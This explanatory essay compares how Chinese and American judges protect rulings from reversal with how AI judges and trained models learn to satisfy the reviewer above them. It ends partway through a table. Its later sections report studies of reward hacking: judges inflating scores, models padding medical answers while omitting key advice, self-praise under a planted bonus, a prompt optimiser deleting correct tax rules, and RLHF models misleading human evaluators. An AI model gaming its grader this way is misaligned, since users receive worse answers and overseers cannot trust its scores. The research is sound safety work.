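Judges may now have less need to present a legal disagreement as a finding of fact. In 2007 the Supreme Court told appeals courts to review all sentences deferentially, including those outside the Guidelines range. Gertner (2021), in *Apprendi/Booker and Anemic Appellate Review*, argues that appeals courts have since largely given up guiding sentencing. If departing is now almost as safe as adjusting, sentences may vary more from judge to judge, but judges may explain them more candidly.

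### Whether careful opinions are a form of protection

Another way to protect a ruling is to explain it well. Trial judges rarely do this at length. *Docketology, District Courts, and Doctrine* (Hoffman, Izenman and Lidicker, 2007) examined every order in 980 cases filed in four federal district courts in 2003. Only 178 of the 5,736 orders (3%) came with a fully reasoned opinion, which the researchers defined as one that appeared in either of two commercial legal databases. Most of the rest dealt with routine matters such as scheduling. Among the 1,091 orders that required more judgment, 16% had an opinion.

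Judges wrote opinions more often when an appeal was likely. In the study's statistical model, a typical case-ending order in Maryland or Northern California had a 10.9% chance of an opinion, while a case-management order, such as a ruling on what evidence the parties must share, had a 3.6% chance. For the case-ending order, the chance rose to 23.6% if someone appealed at any point in the case. The judge's experience and workload made no detectable difference.

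Hoffman and colleagues suggest that judges write opinions because they fear reversal and believe that explaining a decision makes reversal less likely. They quote a bankruptcy judge who had "learned the hard way" that poorly explained decisions later cause trouble for the judges who wrote them. They add that judges may be overreacting, since only a tiny share of closed cases end in reversal.

Hard cases would produce the same pattern, because they take more explaining and give the losers more reason to appeal. An opinion might also cause an appeal by showing the loser which points to attack. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge these problems and leave the question open.

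They did find that judges wrote more opinions when granting summary judgment, which decides a case without a trial, than when granting a motion to dismiss. They took this as a sign that the end of a case isn't the only reason judges write opinions. But the losing side can usually appeal a dismissal that ends the case too. Summary judgment also often involves much more evidence, so the judge may just have had more to explain.

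An opinion written with an appeal in mind is review-proofing only if the judge chose the reasons because they were safe. Clear reasons also help the higher court find mistakes, and appeals courts sometimes send a case back because the trial judge explained too little. Hoffman and colleagues counted opinions but didn't study whether the stated reasons were the real ones, or whether decisions with opinions were correct more often than those without.

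They propose a better test, using changes in what litigants can appeal. Courts have increasingly allowed immediate appeals of decisions about whether a lawsuit can proceed as a class action, on behalf of a large group. If judges began to write more opinions on these decisions once appeals became available, and the mix of cases stayed the same, harder cases would probably not be the reason. Researchers could also check whether the same judges began to rely more on findings of fact and less on rulings of law.

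## What happened when Chinese courts scored judges on reversals

American federal judges lose no pay when a higher court overturns them, but judges in China could lose their bonuses under a national scoring scheme that the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, ran from 2011 to 2014. Chinese courts now review individual cases instead, and take points off judges for some overturned decisions.

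Most Chinese cases start in a basic court, and the loser can appeal to the intermediate court above it. The intermediate court's decision is normally final, although a party can still petition for a retrial.

### How the scoring worked

The Supreme People's Court had to supervise about 120,000 judges in some 3,000 courts, many of which relied on local governments for money. It could not watch the judges directly and doubted that they applied national law as it wanted, so it decided to measure them. In 2011, after a pilot, it fully introduced its Case Quality Assessment System, which combined 31 indices into a single score.

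Two of the indices together carried 40% of the weight. One (19%) measured how often higher courts reversed or remanded a court's first-instance judgments on appeal. The other (21%) measured how often courts reversed or remanded final judgments after a petition.

The Supreme People's Court listed both indices under "fairness". This was agreement scoring, because a decision counted as fair unless another court changed it. According to the US Federal Judicial Center, the court one level up also ran the annual assessments. One index was meant to measure the quality of written judgments directly, but many courts treated it as a formality. Shaanxi province's marking scheme took off points for more than six spelling mistakes.

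Each judge's results counted toward a score for the judge's division and then for the whole court. In some city courts, the annual bonus was as large as the basic salary. A judge who did badly on an important index could lose the bonus, be fined or, in serious cases, be transferred or demoted. Court presidents' own promotions depended partly on how their courts ranked.

Many provincial courts published league tables that ranked courts against their neighbours, with no fixed standard to meet. So some court had to come last, no matter how rarely higher courts overturned decisions.

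### The court at the bottom of the table

A sociologist and a legal scholar obtained the 2012 internal newsletters of "Court J", their name for a busy basic court in a rich coastal city. From October 2010 to the end of 2011, higher courts reversed 73 of its decisions and remanded another 29. That gave it a correction rate of 0.65%, the worst in the city.

Court J's 0.65% rate must cover far more than its appeals, because 102 corrections at that rate implies about 15,700 cases. It therefore isn't directly comparable to the 18% of US federal appeals that end in a reversal or remand. The closest American figure is the 1% of all closed cases that the circuits reversed or remanded. Court J came last even though its rate looks fairly ordinary by that comparison.

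Its leaders ordered a review of every decision that the intermediate court had overturned. There were 16 in the first quarter of 2012. The leaders rated eight "satisfactory", meaning they thought the trial judge had been right. They rated six "basically satisfactory", apparently because the intermediate court had done a better job but had fewer cases and more time. They faulted the trial judge in only two.

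These leaders had an interest in saying so, since last place reflected badly on them and could harm their careers. Nobody independent checked their ratings. But even if only four of the eight "satisfactory" ratings were deserved, a quarter of the corrections would have counted against judges who were right.

The newsletters also suggest why a higher court might overturn a sound decision. In one hit-and-run case, the intermediate court said the facts were unclear but did not say which ones. Court J's leaders thought the real reason was that the defendant's sister had been sending letters to everyone and the intermediate court wanted to stay out of trouble.

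The intermediate court was also scored, and two of its indices rose when it reopened and corrected lower courts' final judgments. These corrections lowered the lower courts' scores. The indices gave higher courts a reason to find mistakes whether or not there were any, but only in retrials of final judgments, not in ordinary appeals.

### What judges did to protect their scores

In Hübert's model, judges who dislike reversals may work harder to avoid them. Chinese judges had limited time to do this, because the scheme also penalised them for taking longer than the normal six months. In the first half of 2012, Court J listed overdue cases in 12 of its newsletters and named the judge responsible for each case.

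Some judges expected the loser to appeal whatever they decided, so they put off the decision anyway by "stopping the clock", which courts allowed for reasons such as waiting for a medical report or new evidence. When Court J examined 200 overdue cases, just under half had a legitimate reason and the right paperwork, and a similar share had a reason but had skipped some of the steps. Only 13 had what the newsletter called a lame excuse, such as repeated mediation that had left no trace in the file. Blatant stalling therefore seems to have been uncommon, but a judge with a legitimate reason for the delay could also have been afraid of an appeal.

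Mediation is a more respectable way to avoid a ruling that might be overturned. The Supreme People's Court wanted more mediation for other reasons, including social stability, and rewarded it in judges' scores. So a high mediation rate might mean that judges feared reversal, were following policy, or wanted the points.

The points clearly mattered. In Court J's province, the mediation rate counted for 12% of a court's score and the rate of withdrawn cases for only 5%. Parties who settled privately would normally withdraw the case, so a newsletter urged judges to have these settlements recorded as court mediations instead. This would raise the court's score without changing the parties' deal.

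Some basic courts went further. They started most cases under a simplified procedure, and when one was about to settle, they moved it to the standard procedure, which is meant for complicated disputes, because mediations counted for more there. Cases that didn't settle stayed under the simplified procedure, where they lowered the score less.

Courts also turned people away. In many parts of China it was hard to file a lawsuit after October, because a case still open at the end of the year would lower the court's clearance rate. The practice started before the Case Quality Assessment System, and the Supreme People's Court designed the index of overdue cases partly to stop it.

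Most of these tricks changed how courts recorded cases, or whether they decided them at all. The newsletters contain instructions from court leaders and lists of late cases, but no comparison of similar disputes before and after the scoring began. They are strong evidence that judges and their managers tried to improve their scores, but much weaker evidence that anyone lost a case because the right ruling seemed risky to the judge.

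The national score rose every year until a slight dip in 2014. If the Supreme People's Court had looked only at the total, it would have concluded that judging in China was steadily improving.

### Asking the higher court how to rule

A Chinese judge who is worried about reversal can also ask the higher court what to do before ruling. This practice, called *qingshi* (requesting instructions), is decades old, often informal, and usually leaves no record that the parties can see.

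The legal scholar Carl Minzner has argued that penalties for wrong decisions encourage judges to consult higher courts before ruling. Chinese courts were counting "incorrectly decided cases" in their annual performance targets by the 2000s, well before the national scoring scheme, and some punished judges for ordinary legal mistakes. A judge who will lose money if the intermediate court disagrees has a strong incentive to find out what that court thinks first. The losing party can still appeal, but the intermediate court has already given its view, possibly without hearing that party's side.

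Asking the higher court for advice before ruling can make a lower court look better while making its results worse, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge working alone would get 20 of 100 hard cases wrong. The losers in those 20 appeal, and the higher court corrects 14, leaving 6 wrong. Now suppose the judge asks first. The higher court is more expert, but it is working from the judge's summary, and it gives the wrong answer in 12 cases. The judge follows its advice, and the higher court upholds the rulings on appeal. Reversals fall from 14 to zero, while wrong final outcomes rise from 6 to 12.

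| | Judge decides alone | Judge asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions at trial | 20 | 12 |
| Reversals | 14 | 0 |
| Wrong results after appeal | 6 | 12 |

Trial decisions improve and reversals disappear, but twice as many litigants end up with the wrong result because the higher court is reluctant to contradict itself. If it looked at each appeal afresh and still caught 70% of the mistakes, fewer than four wrong results would remain, and asking first would be the better system.

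Some of these requests are honest questions about difficult law. The Supreme People's Court recently formalised the procedure for making them, and since 2023 it has also run an online platform where judges can ask legal questions. By early 2026 judges had submitted 920,000 questions and received 890,000 answers, according to the court's annual report to the legislature, *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026). The court says this helps judges across the country apply the law in the same way. Most of the answers are not public (Zhu, *2026 Supreme People's Court Work Report, Part II*, 2026), so a litigant may not know what advice the judge has read.

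### After the rankings

In late December 2014 the Supreme People's Court abolished the rankings. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court overhauls judicial performance indicators* reports that most of the remaining targets became reference data, except for time limits set by law. The court also told judges to stop refusing cases at the end of the year. It acted partly on complaints from the lower courts. He Fan, a judge on the court's research staff, welcomed the decision but said some local leaders were still pressing judges to work overtime to close cases.

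Reversals continued to matter. The Shandong High People's Court's 2018 rules for assessing its own judges, *山东省高级人民法院法官审判业绩考评实施细则（试行）*, list reversed and remanded cases among the measures of quality. The court paid its judges a quarterly bonus based on their points for handling cases. A judge in Beijing told the two researchers that superiors still pressed judges to close cases even though the numbers had changed.

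Comparing the same judges' rulings before and after the rankings ended would not clearly show the effect of penalizing reversals less. Local penalties like Shandong's would blur the comparison, as would the Supreme People's Court's 2015 changes to the rules on judges' responsibility.

Until then, a judge often needed a superior's approval before issuing a judgment. The reform let judges sign most of their own decisions, but made them answerable for those decisions for life. The Supreme People's Court set out the reform in *最高人民法院关于完善人民法院司法责任制的若干意见* (2015). The document says that responsibility should depend on a judge's fault as well as actions, and that judges should face no consequences without a legal basis, so on paper a reversal alone is not enough to punish a judge.

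### A second trial for the judge

The same two researchers later obtained internal case reviews from Court T, their name for a basic court in the suburbs of a major city. They read all 169 reviews from 2020 to 2022. Nearly all concerned decisions that the intermediate court had changed or sent back.

The intermediate court first says whether it thinks the trial judge made a mistake. A working group of three or four judges from Court T then writes a report, and a review committee headed by a vice-president considers it. The court's adjudication committee, a body of senior judges, makes the final decision. Trial judges may submit an explanation, but most don't bother.

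Mistakes count as either "flaws" or "errors". A judge loses 0.1 points for a minor flaw, 0.5 to 1 for a major flaw, 2 for a minor error and more for a major error. In many city courts, a judge earns one point for closing 100 cases without a reversal or remand, so a minor error cancels the credit for 200 cases. Points affect bonuses and promotion.

The researchers' totals imply some of the entries in this table.

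| Year | Cases reviewed | Intermediate court saw a mistake | Court T confirmed a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (last quarter) | 19 | 11 | 10 |
| 2021 | 55 | 29 | 18 |
| 2022 | 95 | At least 62 | 46 |

More than half of the judges' decisions (95 of 169) were not counted against them. Court T never found a mistake where the intermediate court had found none, but it cleared judges in at least 28 cases where the intermediate court had blamed them. The usual explanation is that the two courts had "differing understandings" of the case, which does not count as an error.

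In one contract dispute, a trial judge ordered a couple to pay a builder about a million yuan. The couple said they had spent money on repairs but had no invoices. On appeal, the intermediate court halved the sum without explaining its figures. The trial judge recalled the appeal judge saying that the couple had "disagreed strongly" with the ruling. Court T decided that its judge had followed the law, so it deducted no points.

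This was probably a sensible result, but "differing understandings" doesn't always mean the trial judge was right. In another case, a judge had wrongly decided that Court T had no power to hear a dispute over a loan of more than 23 million yuan. The review committee agreed that the intermediate court had applied the law correctly, but still recommended finding no error by the judge because courts across the city were inconsistent. Reviewers often know the judge and know that they may soon be reviewed themselves. The researchers describe their attitude as "live and let live".

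Judges can lose more credit for small mistakes than for large ones. A judge who got one character of a plaintiff's name wrong was marked down for a major flaw, which at Court T's rates cancels the credit for 50 to 100 cases. The intermediate court found that another judge had misjudged the legal nature of a two-million-yuan penalty payment, but that judge lost no credit.

The second judge had asked higher courts for instructions before ruling. The judge told the reviewers in writing that the provincial-level High Court had approved the ruling in advance and that the intermediate court had also discussed it. The intermediate court overturned it anyway. The reviewers attributed the reversal to different interpretations and found no flaw. Minzner's worry about empty appeals therefore did not come true in this case, but asking for instructions still seems to have protected the judge in the review.

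This gives judges a reason to ask even when they don't expect the answer to prevent a reversal. It is only one case, and the reviewers did not say they spared the judge because of the consultation. Still, formal rules on *qingshi* had evidently not ended private conversations.

The power to excuse a reversal also changes whom a judge has to please. Under the old rankings, the intermediate court's decision counted directly toward the judge's score. Now senior judges in the trial judge's own court can cancel the penalty. Judges told the researchers that cooperative colleagues who respond eagerly to their leaders' policies seem to get more lenient reviews than those known as difficult. If they are right, a judge could protect a bonus by getting along with the vice-president, without learning to decide cases better.

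The researchers also contacted judges at 15 other courts and found case reviews at every one, though the details varied. Basic courts, like Court T, mostly reviewed decisions that had gone to appeal or retrial, so a judge there was unlikely to be penalized for a wrong decision that nobody challenged. High courts, which had fewer cases, commonly reviewed all their judgments.

### Checks before the ruling

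Court leaders have also resumed reviewing decisions before judges issue them. In 2025 they "read and checked" 14.2 million cases, according to the Supreme People's Court, about 39% of all cases Chinese courts concluded that year. A leader who disagrees with a decision is supposed to send the case back to the judges or refer it to a committee, rather than order a different result. The court's president, Zhang Jun, has insisted that this review differs from the old approval system.

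Fan's (2025) study of how Chinese courts manage their judges, *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, describes a cycle in which the courts give judges more power and then look for ways to restrain them. Fan sees both the reading and checking and the newer performance indicators as responses to the 2015 reform. One danger is that they make the hearing less important, because someone who wasn't there may influence the decision. They also make it less clear who is responsible for the decision.

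In this system, a leader may read a judge's draft ruling, an intermediate court may hear the appeal, and a committee may review the reversal. An experienced judge can probably guess what the leader thinks. By the time of the appeal, the ruling may already contain the opinion of someone who will later help decide whether the judge made a mistake.

### Which indicators the Supreme People’s Court uses now

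The Supreme People's Court introduced new national indicators in January 2024. Of the 26 in use that summer, 23 had improved on the year before, according to the court's *SPC holds consultation meeting on judicial adjudication data analysis for H1* (2024). At the same meeting, Zhang addressed old problems, calling for inspections to look for inaccurate data and rushed case closures and warning courts not to manipulate the filing of cases.

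By October 2025, 12 indicators had a benchmark. The Supreme People's Court's *SPC reviews judicial data for first three quarters* (2025) reports that courts beat the benchmark on five and were within a reasonable range on the other seven. It also reports that the rates of appeals, petitions, reversals and remands all fell, and treats this as evidence that first-instance judging improved.

The latest revision came in July 2026, after a two-month trial. The court cut the list from 16 indicators to 11, according to the Supreme People’s Court's *梳理问题 研判态势 优简指标 狠抓落实* (2026), an official account of the meeting that announced it. The account mentions only two by name:

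- the case-to-case ratio, which compares the number of proceedings with the number of original disputes, and so rises when a dispute leads to appeals and retrials
- the appeal rate

The announcement does not say whether reversals and remands are among the 11, but the court still tracks them. In November 2026 it reported that the share of final civil judgments changed or sent back had fallen from 0.16% in 2023 to 0.09% in 2025, according to People's Daily Online's *2023年1月至今年9月，全国法院收案1.66亿件、结案1.61亿件* (2026). The court admitted that the public did not feel the courts had become as fair as these figures might suggest.

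A reversal rate can fall because judges make fewer mistakes, but also because they ask for instructions more often, persuade more people to settle, or face higher courts that are less willing to overturn them. The old national score improved for years while courts were relabelling settlements, so improving figures are weak evidence of better judging.

The appeal rate creates a slightly different incentive from the reversal rate, because every appeal adds to it, even when the intermediate court upholds the ruling. The safest ruling is therefore one that the loser will accept, whether or not it would survive an appeal. A judge who cares about the indicator has a reason to favour the side that is more likely to appeal if it loses. In Hübert's model the judge leans toward the side that is better at winning appeals, but here a side would only need to be more willing to file one. Judges can also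 reduce appeals by explaining their decisions clearly, which is what the court says it wants.

The current scheme has some protection against the worst habits of the old one. Courts aim for a reasonable range instead of the top of a table, and the Supreme People's Court compares them with courts in similar conditions. In October 2026 its officials said that they visit courts whose figures have moved sharply in either direction (Supreme People's Court, *前三季数据会商*, 2026), and checking sudden improvements is a good way to find manipulated data.

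The court calls the indicators a "health check", but in the same July announcement it told local courts to connect the evaluation of cases with the assessment of people. It let them choose suitable measures and weights. Chinese prosecutors, by contrast, have stopped using their own system of evaluation indicators, according to China Daily's *Annual Report on the Rule of Law in China released* (2025).

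### Political control and other countries

Chinese judges can face criminal charges as well as a smaller bonus. In 2013, prosecutors charged a judge in Hebei province with abuse of power after she mediated a private loan dispute in which the parties had hidden evidence. She was eventually cleared. Judges who ask for instructions may fear a prosecution like hers more than they fear losing points.

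Politics also makes it harder to tell review-proofing from obedience. Zhu explains that China's political system treats the courts as a subsidiary part of how the Party and the state govern. Court J told judges in its newsletters that cases involving Taiwanese investors were not a purely legal exercise and could affect the whole city. In 2025 the Communist Party's leadership told local Party committees to support independent judging and called for strict enforcement of the rules on recording interference in cases, as Xinhua's *China issues guidelines highlighting independent, impartial judicial work* (2025) reports. Unlike an American trial judge who telephoned the circuit court for instructions, a Chinese judge who consults a superior about a sensitive case may regard this as part of the job, like the claims handler who follows a rule the firm is entitled to make.

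The detailed evidence comes from two courts out of about 3,000. The researchers chose Court J because it was an extreme case, with a terrible ranking and leaders who wrote about it constantly, so a mid-ranked court may have done much less to improve its score. Court T is probably more typical, but the 15 comparison courts were mostly urban and came from the researchers' own contacts. Judges at those courts could confirm that reviews were common, but not how often a review had changed a ruling.

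Some of what happened in these courts could also happen without an authoritarian government. Relabelling a withdrawn case as a mediation requires only a score, a reward tied to it and some control over the paperwork, all of which can exist in an insurance office. Asking for instructions carries over less easily because it depends on the higher reviewer being willing to answer. Higher courts in China had been answering such requests for decades before anyone attached a national score to reversals.

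## How AI reviewers learn to satisfy the reviewer above them

An AI judge has no bonus or promotion at stake, so it lacks the Chinese judges' reasons for review-proofing. Training can still make its grades suit the reviewer above it, because training favours whatever that reviewer scores well. Few experiments have tested this on AI judges, but many more have tested it on models that answer questions for a single judge to grade.

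### How a model can aim at approval without wanting it

A language model reviewing an answer could write many different judgments, each with some probability. To train it, developers collect several of these judgments, have a grader score them, and adjust the model's parameters to make the high-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this many times reinforces whatever the high-scoring judgments have in common. The model becomes more accurate if the grader reliably gives accurate judgments higher scores, but its judgments also get longer if the grader gives long ones higher scores.

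Prendergast's worker needed a hint about the manager's opinion and a reason to use it. A model in training needs neither.

Selection has a similar effect without changing the model. Suppose a team writes 50 versions of a judge's instructions and keeps the one that a meta-judge scores highest. As an invented example, assume that the versions' real quality has a standard deviation of 5 points, and so do the meta-judge's errors. On average, the winner will score about 16 points above a typical version but be only about 8 points better, because the team has also selected for errors in the winner's favour. If all 50 versions were equally good, the winner would still appear to be about 11 points better than average.

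### From human reviewers to models that review themselves

By 2018, researchers were proposing stacked oversight because they worried that people would eventually be unable to judge AI systems' work unaided. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed that year, people train a model on tasks they can judge and then use it to help them judge harder ones. In amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and combines a model's answers to them. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Both designs keep a person involved at every level.

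Later designs handed more of the reviewing to models. In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues (2024), a model grades its own answers and trains on the grades. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, by Wu and colleagues, argues that this method stalled because it improved the answers but not the grading, and adds a meta-judge to train the judge as well.

### One round of training, step by step

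The same small model plays all three roles in Wu and colleagues' method. A round goes like this:

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. Acting as judge, it grades each answer 11 times on a five-point scale. The average becomes the answer's score.
3. For each prompt, the researchers pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one. When several answers have nearly the same score, they choose the shortest as the winner or the longest as the loser.
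4. They then take the answer whose grades varied most. Acting as meta-judge, the model compares the judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders, and picks the more accurate one. A formula like the one behind chess ratings turns the results into a ranking.
5. The researchers train the model to make the winning answers more likely relative to the losing ones, and the top-ranked judgments more likely relative to the bottom-ranked ones. The updated model plays all three roles in the next round.

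No step checks a judgment against a known answer. The meta-judge has the same parameters as the judge, so it isn't better informed, although comparing two judgments may be easier than writing one. A model can also grade its own work too leniently. When Shao and colleagues had a model write a proof and grade it in one go, it tended to rate the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

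The judge, as well as the meta-judge, can introduce a bias toward longer answers into this loop. When Wu and colleagues turned off the rule favouring short answers in the fourth round, answers averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003.

They did not remove the meta-judge's preference for high scores. When two judgments gave the same answer different scores, the meta-judge preferred the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also came to favour whichever judgment it read first. When the scores were equal, it chose the first judgment 88% of the time, up from 48%.

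The judge's grades moved in the same direction. After two rounds, its average score for answers from the original model had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. It also began giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although it had been told to use whole numbers.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly a mild preference can build up. Suppose an answer deserves a 4, but the judge gives it a 5 half the time. In each round, the meta-judge compares random pairs of judgments, and the judge then gives 4s and 5s in the same proportions as the winning judgments. The table shows how often the judge gives the inflated score.

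| How often the meta-judge prefers the 5 to the 4 | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 44% | 37% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 63% | 57% | 63% | 79% |
| 98% | 74% | 92% | Nearly 100% |

In the top row, the meta-judge is wrong more than a third of the time, but training on its verdicts still makes the judge more accurate. In the third row, the meta-judge is wrong as often as it was right in the top row, and the judge ends up wrong about four times in five. The real meta-judge's preference did not stay at 63%, because every update to the judge also changed the meta-judge.

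### What happened to the judge's accuracy

A judge that gives higher scores isn't necessarily less useful. If every answer's score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, and the model learns to answer from the ranking. Wu and colleagues therefore compared the judge's rankings with human ones. They trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds, and its answering in all four. The table shows how often the judge agreed with humans, with the same figures for a version of the self-rewarding method that never trains the judge.

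| | With a meta-judge | Without a meta-judge |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| After round 1 | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| After round 2 | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| After round 3 | 63.4% | 60.2% |
| After round 4 | 63.0% | 61.5% |

Agreement fell, rose, and then returned to about where it started. Wu and colleagues suggest that the later decline came from the model's own answers drifting away from the human-written ones in the test. With only 190 prompts, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The judge clearly adopted the meta-judge's bias toward high scores, but there is no clear sign that it became worse, or much better, at telling good answers from bad ones.

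The verifier that Shao and colleagues trained to find faults in proofs was under a better-informed reviewer, a meta-verifier trained on examples that mathematicians had rated. As described earlier, the meta-verifier's ratings of the verifier's analyses rose while the accuracy of its proof scores stayed the same. The way the reward was calculated helps explain this. A verifier that gives a proof the expert's score keeps the meta-verifier's full rating, while one that is half a point off keeps only half. A wrong score therefore increases the reward only if it more than doubles the rating. Ratings already averaged 0.85 and could not go above 1, so this was rarely possible.

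In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labels with automatic ones. The verifier analysed each new proof several times, and a majority vote of meta-verifications decided whether the faults it reported were real. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof counted as correct. If every analysis missed a proof's faults, the proof would be wrongly labelled correct, and training on that label would reward the verifier for missing those faults again.

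The team reports that its automatic labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but gives no figure. When mathematicians graded the finished system's best proofs, it scored 118 out of 120 on a 2024 university competition in which the top human score was 90. This result makes a serious decline in the verifier unlikely, though it doesn't show how many flawed proofs the verifier let through.

Other designs use the higher reviewer as a filter. In *CAPE* (2025), a meta-verifier discards any reported fault it judges unfounded, which reportedly cut the rate of invented faults from 19% to 4%. This can remove false alarms but can't restore a fault that the verifier missed. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* describes a method by Li and colleagues that keeps only the judgments a group of models scores above a threshold. This improved precision by more than 15% on a benchmark with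 known answers. So a higher AI reviewer can recognise better judgments, at least when it can discard the doubtful ones. Neither result shows what a judge would learn if trained on these verdicts.

Teams can also select among versions of a judge's instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a judge of software quality, and a program kept the version whose scores came closest to reference scores. In an early run, the rewriting model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The program could no longer read the judge's output, so it recorded a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The program selected the placeholder as the best version, and only a human audit caught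 the mistake.

In later work, a version of the judge matched the reference scores on 80% of the 15 software projects used to tune it, but on only 51.9% of all 54. Engineers scored 15 of the projects and a model tuned to imitate them scored the rest, so some of the drop may come from the change of scorer. Even so, a team that looked only at the first figure would have greatly overestimated its judge.

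Few experiments train a judge on a higher reviewer's verdicts and also measure the judge's accuracy, and the survey calls research on meta-judging "sparse". The two described here found no lasting loss of accuracy, but one kept expert scores in the reward for most of the experiment, and the other had a small test set. Neither tested whether the judge would adopt a known bias planted in the higher reviewer, although researchers have run that kind of test on answering models.

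### Medical models that please their judge

Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a judge becomes part of the treatment once a team uses its scores to choose a prompt or train a model. Their example is an AI scribe that writes up a patient's visit but leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't include follow-up advice, the note may pass. Training on that verdict could make the omission more common while the judge's scores keep rising.

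AI judges seem to be poor at noticing omissions. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight designs of AI judge did little better than chance at telling a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact missing, though they were good at spotting added or altered facts. A second AI judge might not help, because in tests on a system that advises doctors who treat children, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. If a judge and its meta-judge both overlook missing facts, training cannot correct the judge.

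AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score without doing the task better. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines it as a model learning to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it. Researchers usually test for it by having a second, stronger judge grade the same answers and checking whether the gap between the two judges' scores grows.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. An AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. One version of the experiment used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers asked three leading models whether the answers really met the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit.

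The share of new medical credits that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. A more accurate reviewer therefore left the model much less to exploit. On a separate medical test with criteria written by physicians, the model trained under the weak judge improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

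The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When the three leading models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it they preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. About 90% of the points in the rubrics were for including something, so the model could gain more points by adding material than by avoiding mistakes.

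*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces a similar loss to how judges add up the criteria. The researchers trained a small model on medical conversations and scored it with two sets of criteria. On criteria like those in training, its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. An AI judge, not doctors, scored the answers in both cases.

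The trained model wrote answers about four times as long as before. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it produced nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Making answers 42% shorter did not improve the second score, so length wasn't the main cause of the loss. Giving credit for a group of criteria only when the answer met all of them, without changing their wording, recovered about a third of the loss.

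The researchers could see the problem before training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out the most important advice, name one more item, and still earn a higher reward.

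Pleasing a judge isn't always harmful. When the same researchers trained a model on writing tasks, two AI judges that had no rubric nearly always preferred its work to the original model's. For science, one judge strongly preferred the trained model and the other strongly preferred the original.

### What happens when researchers plant the bias

In these medical studies, nobody knew beforehand exactly what the judge would overvalue. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias themselves in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave a small model its ordinary score from an AI judge, plus a bonus whenever an answer contained one of four chosen features: certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, or praise for the answer itself. They tried each feature on medical questions and on a test of following instructions.

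The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, and in each the total score kept rising while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. The medical model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus and 42.8 before any training.

In the other two runs, the bonus had no visible effect. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model hardly ever produced the feature by chance, so training had almost nothing to reinforce. The model also learned a feature sooner if it tended to appear in good answers early in training. This is a bad sign for AI judges trained to match a meta-judge's preferences, because thorough judgments are often long. If the meta-judge favors length, the judge's work could improve at first and then keep getting longer.

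### Choosing prompts that suit the judge

In a case from Wahi's report, a model learned to satisfy an AI judge without any training. A contract-review system had to explain the problems it found, and the judge compared its explanations with those of human reviewers. A model that rewrote the system's instructions told it to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of terms the judge favoured. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding problems.

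A mistake in the reference answers did more damage. Some contracts that broke tax rules were labelled acceptable. When the system correctly flagged the missing tax clauses, the judge marked it wrong, and the rewriting model deleted the tax rules from the system's instructions. The system had been right until its developers optimised it to agree with the labels. Wahi tested ten sets of cases, some with fewer than 20 cases, so the report shows that these failures happen but not how often.

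A prompt can also produce a real improvement that the judge exaggerates. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt meant to stop medical models from giving confident answers on too little evidence. Unsafe answers fell by 24.7 percentage points according to one AI judge, but by only 13.1 points according to a judge from another company's model family. Control prompts confirmed that the models' behaviour had changed. However, the share of correct diagnoses also fell, from 80.3% to 50.3%, and a team that chose prompts by the safety score alone would miss this.

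### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the most widely discussed experiment on pleasing human graders. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then trains the main model to earn high scores from it. Wen and colleagues trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. No suitable human ratings existed for the programs, so they rewarded code that passed two simple tests, similar to those people wrote when checking programs by hand.

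They then asked people to judge the results. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each reading question, and ten programming students had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Rise in overall approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
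|---|---|---|---|
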